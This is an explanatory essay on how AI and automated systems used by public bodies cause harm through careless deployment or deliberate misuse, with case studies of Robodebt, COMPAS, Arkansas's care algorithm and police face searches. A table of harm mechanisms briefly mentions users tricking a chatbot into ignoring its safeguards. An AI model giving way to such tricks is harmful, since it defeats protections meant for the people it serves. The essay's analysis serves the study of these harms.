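# Careless deployment and deliberate misuse as two paths to harm from AI

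## What separates carelessness from intent

Public bodies in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI), defined broadly here to include simple automated scoring, to check benefit claims, assess defendants, search for suspects and watch public places. These systems harm people in two main ways. Some agencies deploy a system carelessly and hurt people they did not mean to hurt, while others use a system that works well to watch, punish or silence people.

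Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, many welfare recipients got letters demanding repayment of debts they did not owe, because software worked from the wrong figures. In Moscow, police have stopped people who had earlier attended protests, after face recognition cameras correctly identified them in metro stations. More accurate software would have spared the Australians those letters, but it would only have made the protesters easier to find.

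*Careless deployment* means using a system without the care its risks call for, but with no wish to harm the people affected. *Deliberate misuse* means using a system to harm, control or silence people, whether or not its maker intended that. If the maker built the system for that purpose, the misuse is *harm by design*. A police chief who uses cameras to frighten people away from protests is engaged in deliberate misuse, even if he sincerely believes he is keeping order, because he is using them to control or silence people.

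### The people and the numbers

A *developer* is the organisation that builds a system or model. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as a police force or a benefits agency. A *supplier* sells or hosts the system and is often the developer as well. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) gives the example of an insurer whose customer service chatbot OpenAI builds on its model GPT-5. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the customers are the users. But when a public body deploys a system, usually the user is a caseworker or an officer inside the agency, and the person who gets hurt never touches the system and may not know it exists.

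Agencies can seldom directly measure what they care about, so they use a *proxy*, something they can measure instead. Police records, for instance, contain arrests rather than crimes. A developer who trains a system on those records gets predictions of where police will make arrests, and so partly of where police will go.

Many systems give each person a score, and the agency picks a *threshold*, the score above which it takes action. A *false positive* is a person the system flags who does not have the property it looks for. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives. The share of flagged people who are false positives depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of people in the searched group who have the property. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 benefit claimants cheat, a base rate of 1%, and the software flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of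 the honest claimants. It then flags 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people. The software classifies about 95% of all claimants correctly, but about 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

### A scale of fault

Criminal law recognizes several degrees of fault between a wish to harm and plain bad luck. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 case about which crimes count as violent felonies, Justice Elena Kagan ranked four mental states from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. She took definitions from the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute published by the American Law Institute. American federal law has no uniform definitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, and courts sometimes look to the Code. The ranking helps courts decide who deserves punishment and how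 much. The AI examples that follow illustrate these mental states and are not legal judgments.

A person acts with purpose when he "consciously desires" the result, according to the opinion as quoted by the American Law Institute (2021). For example, someone acts with purpose if they use a "nudify" app to turn a woman's photograph into a fake nude image in order to humiliate her.

A person acts with knowledge of a harm, even without wanting it, if they are aware that it is "practically certain to follow". Starbucks introduced software that set shifts by predicted store traffic, and staff got schedules that changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied widely. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company deployed the software to cause hardship. But a manager who saw what the schedules did to people and kept the software for the savings would still be acting with knowledge.

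Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recount that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. Nobody at Uber wanted a death, but the engineers almost certainly knew that the brake was there to prevent crashes.

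The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* describes a negligent person as one who does not see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Arkansas used an algorithm to set home care hours for people with disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The software had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had miscalculated care for more than 19% of beneficiaries.

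A blameless accident, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, is less culpable than negligence. *Risk Areas*, a summary of Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety, gives a hypothetical example that could qualify. An AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and this causes a power cut. If the operator had inspected the line on schedule and tested the agent properly, there may be no one to blame. Documented cases are hard to name because outsiders rarely learn which checks an operator carried out.

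Deliberate misuse involves purpose, the top of this scale. Careless deployment covers recklessness and negligence, and a blameless accident belongs to neither category. Knowledge is harder to place, because a deployer who knows that harm will follow but does not want it falls under careless deployment by the definitions above, yet lawyers rank that state of mind right next to purpose. Many mixed cases begin there. An agency can also move up the scale without changing its code. An error it had no reason to suspect becomes negligence once complaints pile up unread, and recklessness once someone has read them and carries on.

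### Six mechanisms and 200 incidents

Hoffmann made the most careful attempt to count how often each path occurs, in October 2025. The count draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that has gathered more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses since November 2020. Hoffmann began with more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied in depth, traced the "chain of harm" in each (the events between deployment and injury), and looked for recurring patterns. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

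| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | "Nudify" apps |
| AI misuse (intentional) | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to produce hateful speech |
| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | An attacker exploits a security weakness | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
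| AI failures (unintentional) | The system errs, breaks down or gives biased results | Arkansas's home care algorithm |
| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | The people who should catch an error let it through | Reviewers of an English test for UK visas upheld more than half of the cheating flags from software that had flagged 97% of recordings |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system does damage as a side effect of where the deployer put it | Gunfire detectors in Chicago doubled police dispatches of that kind, and officers reached emergency callers later |

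Hoffmann's "misuse" is narrower than deliberate misuse as defined above, because it covers only uses that the developer did not intend. A police force that tracks dissidents with a tool made for that purpose would fall under harm by design. Hoffmann puts AI weapons and some police systems in that category, and notes that armies may use such weapons lawfully against combatants. Classifying a harm as "by design" therefore does not determine whether it is legitimate.

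The incidents in the first stage were not randomly selected, and the database had grown by more than half since that work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore tested the six mechanisms on a new random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, linked to 89 incidents. The counts do not add up to 200 because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident. In 48 incidents, nearly a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, since outsiders usually cannot see which model a harmful product uses. All 48 still involve intent rather than carelessness, because somebody meant harm in each. But it is unclear whether that was the developer or only the user, and so whom a regulator should go after.

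Overall, most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. Two features of the method affect that result in opposite directions. One is how it classifies doubtful cases. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and that harm by design can be hard to tell from integration harm without seeing how developers and deployers made their decisions. The method presumes that such harms were unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption is fair when accusing people, but in a count it means that intentional harms are recorded as unintentional when the intent is well hidden, and governments are better than most at hiding their intent.

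The data themselves have the opposite bias, because the database depends on journalism and so includes too many of the incidents that grab attention. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented next to human misuse, which has dominated recent public debate about generative AI. A scheduling tool that makes thousands of people's weeks a little worse is less likely to be reported. Nobody has measured either bias. The 89 failures are good evidence that agencies and companies keep deploying systems that do not work, but they are not a reliable measure of the ratio between carelessness and intent.

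A second count of the same database, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, gives a different result. It uses a large language model to classify the incident reports and has tagged 51% of them as intentionally caused. The repository also reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Most of these intentional incidents have little to do with public bodies. Of the 426 incidents that the tracker attributes to malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common type of system involved is the deepfake video generator.

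It is also unclear how well anyone can judge intent from a news report. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on a set of answers. On the causal questions, which include intent, all eight language models tested matched the agreed answers more often than the experts had matched each other. This is reassuring about the models, but the experts' disagreement suggests that the questions are hard to answer consistently. However, the sample was tiny, and the published score combines intent with who caused the harm and when.

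### Different actors, different remedies

Telling carelessness from intent matters in practice because the two call for different remedies, applied by different people. Hoffmann observes that security practices can reduce misuse and attacks but not integration harm, and that performance standards can reduce AI failures but not the weaknesses of human oversight. When someone intends harm, there is an identifiable person to stop, but unintended harm usually has to be fixed by several parties at once: the developer who tests, the agency that chooses the task, the staff who check results, and the people affected, who can say what is going wrong.

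Many remedies for carelessness also depend on the deployer wanting to avoid harm. In an impact assessment, an agency identifies the people a system might hurt and consults them before adopting it. A well-meaning agency may change its plans as a result, but one that wants to frighten its critics can take the predicted harm as evidence that the system will work. Remedies for misuse, in turn, may not prevent careless harm. A developer can restrict access to a powerful model and monitor its users, but this would not have helped in Arkansas, where the state was a legitimate customer with a faulty formula.

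Google DeepMind's scheme follows the same reasoning. *Risk Areas* groups risks by what changes the choice of mitigation, and the presence of an adversary changes it most. If a user is trying to cause harm, the mitigations are security, access restrictions and monitoring. If an AI system causes harm by mistake, ordinary safety engineering (testing, verification, redundancy) can greatly reduce the risk. The scheme fits public bodies imperfectly because it defines misuse as something a user does against the developer's intent, and a ministry that commissions its own surveillance system acts in line with that intent.

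### The objection from structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that talk of accidents and misuse has been useful, but object that it focuses attention on the last step in the causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. This focus steers policy towards ethics guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. Similarly, they want analysts to examine the incentives and surroundings that make a harmful act likely, no matter who commits it.

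Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that few of them had sought. The railways ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. Uber's disabled brake is a modern example. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. A more cautious engineer would have faced the same pressure.

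The argument also applies fairly easily to public agencies. NarxCare, an American tool, scores patients for their risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says that doctors should use the score to inform their judgment, not replace it. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the score, and that patients with severe pain have trouble getting medication. Calling each doctor careless explains very little, since the arrangement was set up by legislators far removed from decisions about individual patients.

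The best reply to this objection comes from *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone that largely agrees with it. The post treats structure as a perspective on risk, not a third category alongside accident and misuse. Any harm can have structural causes, even if it also involves incompetence or malice, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk "is structural". One can instead ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. On this view, the Uber crash involved some incompetence and some bad incentives, and an investigator should look for both. The post does accept that harm can occur without malice or incompetence, as when competition pushes capable, well-meaning people to hand more and more control to AI systems.

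That seems right, and it narrows the use of the distinction between carelessness and intent. Asking whether a deployer meant harm helps settle who should answer for it and what kind of safeguard could work, but it doesn't explain why the deployer acted as it did. The question is still worth asking about public bodies, because a named agency nearly always signed the contract and could have declined to.

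### Is "accident" the wrong word?

Krueger (2023) made a harsher attack in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) Krueger expects reckless and negligent deployment to be the norm for any technology that can seriously harm third parties, unless regulators step in. Calling the result an accident, Krueger argues, excuses the people responsible, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. The word "misuse" suggests villains who achieved exactly the harm they intended, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most of the danger comes from people between these extremes, who accept some risk to everyone else in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger later clarified that the objection was to the dichotomy and not to the two words.

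Several readers replied that people are often blamed for accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and hold Boeing responsible for them, and that "structural" is the word that suggests nobody was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes cited the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The presidential commission on it had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. John Wentworth said that to an engineer, an accident typically is a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated.

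Much of that exchange is about what the word "accident" suggests, which people hear differently, but some of it is about substance. Byrnes defended the underlying contrast, between an AI system that does what its designers wanted and one that does something they never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that all talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and asked whether "intended" means that people sought an outcome or only that they could predict it. This is the distinction between purpose and knowledge again, and a two-way split cannot express it. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as describing events that are negligent but unintended, and so fall between accident and misuse. Careless deployment belongs in that middle category, since the term implies blame, as "accident" does not.

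Of the replies to Krueger, Rob Bensinger's matters most for public bodies. He suggested that the dichotomy between carelessness and misuse looks strained when one thinks only about human extinction, but clearer when one thinks about dangers such as totalitarianism. Krueger's argument relies on the fact that hardly anyone wants the world to end, so almost no cases count as misuse. But many governments want to silence their critics. State use of AI therefore includes many cases of both carelessness and misuse, and Krueger's warning applies mainly to those on the border between the two.

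### Intent in other taxonomies

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell give the border between carelessness and intent its own category, willful indifference. Their *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, sorts risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to a risk, whether the actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also lists. One covers harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, and two cover technology whose effects are larger or more harmful than expected. The other three are willful indifference, weaponization by criminals and weaponization by states. Willful indifference corresponds roughly to knowledge and recklessness on the legal scale. Separating state from criminal weaponization is sensible because a state can also write the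 law that would forbid its conduct.

The broadest survey is *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Of the risks that could be classified, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, and for the rest the original authors had not made the intent clear. These percentages count the risks experts have written down and don't measure how often harm occurs. The definition is unusual because it depends on what someone expected rather than what they aimed at. Hoffmann treats Starbucks' schedules as unintentional because the company did not aim to cause hardship, but under the repository's definition they would be intentional if the company expected it.

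An earlier version of the repository, with 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks, breaks the figures down further. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) coded each risk as its source presented it and did not try to infer intent. The most common combination was intentional harm by humans after deployment, at 18% of all risks, followed by unintentional harm by AI systems after deployment, at 15%. Unintentional harm by humans after deployment, the closest match to careless deployment, made up 5%. Experts who write about AI risk mostly describe malicious people or faulty machines, and give much less space to the official who buys a system, uses it for the wrong problem and does not check.

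## Asking a system the wrong question

A benefits agency wants to know whether it overpaid someone, and a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Neither fact is in a database, so they use a computer to answer a question about a proxy instead. The agency checks whether the employer's figure exceeds the one the claimant reported, and the judge gets an estimate of how often police rearrested people with files like the defendant's.

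In the social sciences, *validity* means how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, apply the idea to algorithms that inform decisions about people. They argue that flaws in how developers formulate a problem can undermine the case for using a predictive tool at all. Such flaws are easy to miss because a tester who only checks software against its specification will not find a mistake in the specification itself.

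### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The software used fixed rules written by programmers, not machine learning, and the most important rule was a division. The case still belongs in an account of AI because officials made the mistake when they decided what to compute and from which data, a step that every automated system requires. A more sophisticated program with the same data and the same task would have produced the same false debts. The arithmetic is also simple enough to check on paper.

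By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight, so that someone who earned little or nothing in a fortnight would get help then. The department checked people's fortnightly declarations against the tax office's records of what employers reported paying them. Employers did not have to give a period of work more precise than the financial year, so the records often didn't show when in the year people had earned the money.

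The department had compared these records for years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. Under Robodebt, the department dropped these investigations and planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible.

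When the software found a mismatch, the department sent a letter or an electronic message. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the class action described these messages as pointing out a difference between the two sets of income figures and asking the recipient to check, confirm or update the information. Staff had left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people online. If a recipient did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software used *income averaging*, which spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) places the averaging before the letter, as the way the department identified a suspected overpayment, but describes the same calculation.

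People who replied could end up no better off. The letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and the total, and some did so because the total was right. Nobody warned them that the department would average that total across fortnights in which they had not worked. They had truthfully confirmed how much they earned that year, but the department used their answer as if they had also confirmed earning it in equal instalments.

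People who didn't reply got the same result. The department wrote to former recipients at old postal addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The Australian Senate describes the change as a reverse onus of proof, since anyone who disputed a debt had to produce documents to refute it. This was often impossible, because the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, the reviews went back as far as five years, and some employers had gone out of business.

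Finally, the software recorded an overpayment as a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged income exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit. The department could add a 10% penalty. The department then took the money from current benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, or used debt collectors.

### The arithmetic of a false debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefits and correctly declares no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

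The real income tests differed between payments, so this example uses a simplified one. The first A$150 earned each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. On an income of A$1,000, she should lose half of A$850, or A$425. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, that adds up to a debt of A$5,525 when she actually owes nothing, and a 10% penalty would add another A$552.50.

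The employer's figure and every calculation are accurate, but the annual total does not contain the information the department needs. A second woman might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the same 13 fortnights and hidden her wages.

| | Lost her job halfway through the year | Hid a steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings while on benefit | A$0 a fortnight | A$1,000 a fortnight |
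| Declared earnings while on benefit | A$0 a fortnight | A$0 a fortnight |
| Employer's figure for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Debt she really owes | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The department's data on the two women are identical, so no formula can tell them apart without more information, such as a payslip.

Deanna Amato was in much the same position as the first woman. She had worked full time for six months, then stopped to study, and claimed a student payment only after that. The department averaged her wages over the whole year. Her test case in the Federal Court led the government to concede in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

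Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. In his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford measured how many recipients had stable incomes. He used government data from 2010–11 to 2018–19 on the payments that accounted for about 91% of the people under review. He reports in a summary for Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year. The share was about 5% for Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and for Austudy, a student payment, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of people with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

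An averaged debt is unreliable when a person's income is unstable, but the person may still owe something. Some recipients had declared too little. The government eventually cancelled the averaged debts instead of recalculating them all, so the exact proportion that were false is unknown. The pilot gave the department an early indication. According to a passage in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concluded from the pilot that at full scale about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

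In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many files as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against approximately 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded that money and paid A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. The new settlement provides up to a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. Services Australia expects payments to start in October 2026 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

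An earlier judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), held that the flaw should have been obvious to senior public servants and ministers, since many people on benefits work casually or for part of the year. That would be at least negligence, though the verdict later became harsher because of evidence of what officials knew and hid.

Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013 to review unemployment claims in place of 400 employees. Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*, report that MiDAS found fraud twice as often as the earlier manual process, and that an estimated 85% of those findings were wrong. Lawsuits alleged that the state had no human review and accused claimants of fraud without enough evidence. Fraud requires dishonesty, and a discrepancy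 between two records cannot show whether the claimant lied, misread a form or did nothing wrong.

### COMPAS and the rearrest proxy

A payslip could have settled most Robodebt cases because the question was about the past, but no document can show whether a defendant will offend again. American courts use risk scores to estimate this. The best known is COMPAS, from the company Northpointe. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, describes judges using such predictions to help decide whom to release before trial, whom to send to drug treatment and how long a sentence should be.

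Reoffending is usually measured by rearrest, which misses people who commit crimes without being caught and counts people who are arrested by mistake. It can also cover far more than the danger that worries a judge. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made COMPAS famous, followed defendants for two years and counted arrests for any crime, including driving with an expired licence. Police rearrested 61% of the people COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend, a result ProPublica called "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip".

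ProPublica's main finding was about race. It analysed the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared the mistakes for Black and white defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the rates below. "Higher risk" means a medium or high score, as *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) explains, though many retellings omit this.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
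|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair by a different measure. Black and white defendants labeled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend, which statisticians call *predictive parity*. A closely related property, *calibration*, requires each score to correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group. Judges have good reason to want this, because otherwise the same score would be weaker evidence of risk for some defendants than for others. ProPublica answered that the company was looking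 at the test from its customers' side, and that the test looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

### Why both kinds of fairness cannot hold

Both sides had their figures right. In general, no score can satisfy both of them when the groups have different base rates.

Suppose police later rearrest 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. A tool meets Northpointe's standard because 60% of its flags are right in each group. It also flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested in each group.

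| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People whom police rearrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags (40% of all flags) | 200 | 120 |
| People whom police do not rearrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

More people in group A will be rearrested, so the tool makes more correct flags there. It also makes more wrong flags, because 40% of flags are wrong in both groups. Since group A has fewer people who will not be rearrested, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

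The same reasoning works for any numbers. Write *p* for the base rate, *v* for the share of flags that are right and *c* for the share of future arrestees that the tool catches. Then the false positive rate is

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *c*.

If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly and a tool that catches nobody.

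A developer can trade one inequality for another. If the tool lowered group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of its flags correct, it would catch only about 26% of group A's future arrestees, compared with 60% of group B's. Setting a stricter threshold for one group can also narrow the gap, but then two people with the same estimated risk are treated differently because of their group. Any public body that scores people, from a Florida court to Amsterdam's welfare office, has to decide which inequality to accept. Better engineering can reduce all the errors by making the tool more accurate, but it doesn't remove the need for that decision.

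### Which gap counts as bias?

Many specialists agree with Northpointe on the definition. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that unequal false positive rates do not measure racial bias as she defines it, and that most other researchers don't use them that way either. The calculation above supports her, because Group A's rate is higher even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The gap alone therefore cannot show that a tool treats people of equal risk differently.

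But that defence relies on base rates from arrest records. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference in offending. A score could then predict *arrest* equally well for both groups and still overstate the risk of *crime* for Black defendants. Neither Northpointe's test nor ProPublica's would reveal this, because both used rearrest as a proxy for crime. The two sides disagreed about how to distribute errors, but both had to assume that rearrest was a good enough way to identify those errors.

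*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap remains. But the share of flagged defendants who reoffended depends on the base rate, so it must have been lower than the published figure.

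The base rate matters even more when a court is trying to prevent violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines how well COMPAS predicts violent reoffending, using a likelihood ratio of 4.3, which means the tool flags people who go on to reoffend violently 4.3 times as often as people who do not. Multiplying the odds of reoffending before the test by 4.3 gives the odds that a flag is right. In Broward County, where the base rate on a broad definition of violence was 17.3%, a flag was right 47% of the time. The paper puts typical rearrest rates for violent felonies before trial at only 2% to 5%. At 2%, the odds start at 2 to 98 and rise to 8.6 to 98, so about 8% of flags are right. A court that detained everyone flagged would then lock up 12.5 people for each offence it prevented, compared with 5.5 at a base rate of 5%.

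These projections assume that the likelihood ratio stays at 4.3 when the definition of violence gets narrower, and it might not. Even if it doesn't, a tool would have to be much better than COMPAS for most of its flags for such rare events to be right.

The same paper reports false positive rates for violent reoffending of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants. On average, the Black defendants had 3.54 recorded risk factors and the white defendants 1.96. To explain the gap, the paper argues that closer surveillance puts more risk factors on a person's file, and that false positives then grow faster than the factors do. The Broward data fit this account, but the paper presents them as an illustration and does not claim to have isolated the effect of surveillance.

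### The case against predicting individuals

Some critics think the trouble goes well beyond COMPAS. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base decisions about that person on the prediction. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. To test those claims, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents, found 47 real applications, and checked the eight most consequential ones against seven common criticisms. They concluded that the flaws recur across very different settings and are hard to fix technically. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws.

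A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court may learn that a defendant will probably miss his next hearing without learning whether he means to flee or can't get time off work, or whether a text message the day before would be enough to get him there. The judge has to choose an intervention, and the prediction only estimates what will happen without one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the related point that developers tend to build decision systems as prediction tools when the real problem is choosing an intervention.

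Decisions also affect the data. If a court jails everyone with a high score, it never finds out which of them would have stayed out of trouble, and its records will contain no evidence that the score was too harsh.

Defenders of risk scores reply that officials make predictions too, and often make them badly. A judge who must consider whether a defendant is dangerous has to predict the defendant's behaviour with or without software. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) draws on research comparing human and statistical predictions that dates back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in a 1954 book and found that simple statistical rules usually did at least as well as trained clinicians.

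A formula is also easier to examine than a judge's private estimates. ProPublica could calculate error rates for thousands of defendants because Northpointe's tool had produced a score for each of them. An unaided judge leaves no such scores, so the judge's error rates may well have a racial gap as wide as the one in Broward County without anyone being able to measure it.

This is a good reply to anyone who would remove the score and leave the judge to guess. It also weakens the presumption that Wang and colleagues propose, since a human forecast needs justifying as well. But comparisons of accuracy usually test how well people and formulas predict an outcome in the records. If rearrest is a poor proxy for danger, predicting it better than a judge does not show that a formula is better at predicting danger. A bad rule also affects more people than one judge's prejudice, because it reaches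 everyone it covers and not just the people in one courtroom. Malik and colleagues observe this of MiDAS, whose faults exposed all applicants to the same mistreatment.

The reply is weakest for Robodebt, because the department didn't need to predict or estimate anything. Its officers could already find out what people had earned in a given fortnight by asking the employer.

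## Misreading the answer, and why human review misses it

Robodebt's officials asked a question that could not be answered from their data. An agency can also hurt someone by reading too much into a reasonable answer to a reasonable question. Police face searches are the clearest example. A detective with a picture of an unknown thief wants to know who the thief is, but the software only lists the faces in a database that look most like the picture. Under police rules, such a result is often just a lead to follow up, but in a growing number of American cases officers have treated it as an identification.

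### How a police face search works

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Dillon is now suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the search almost step by step. It is one side's account, and his lawyers mark several details as things they believe but have not confirmed.

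A search starts with a *probe image*, a picture of the unknown person. Poor light, low resolution, shadows and a turned head all make the result less reliable, and surveillance footage often has several of these faults. In Dillon's case, an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's footage. The lawyers believe the search used these photographs rather than stills from the video file.

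The software finds the face in the probe image, converts it into a *template*, a set of numbers describing it, and compares this with the templates in a *gallery* of known faces. Galleries often include driving licence photographs as well as mugshots, so people who have never been arrested can appear in the results. FACES, a Florida system open to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, contained more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies had access to it.

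Each comparison produces a *similarity score*, which measures how close two templates are. Some systems show it as a percentage, so a score of 93% is easy to misread as a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The score depends on the two images, not on whether the culprit is in the gallery or how many other people look like him.

The software then sorts the results into a *candidate list*, with the highest score first. The list may contain dozens or hundreds of people, and at most one of them is the culprit. If he isn't in the gallery, the software still ranks someone first, even though everyone on the list is innocent.

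An officer or analyst looks through the list and picks a name. In Dillon's case, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search for the Jacksonville Beach police. According to the lead investigator's notes, the sergeant told him the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or how poor the pictures were.

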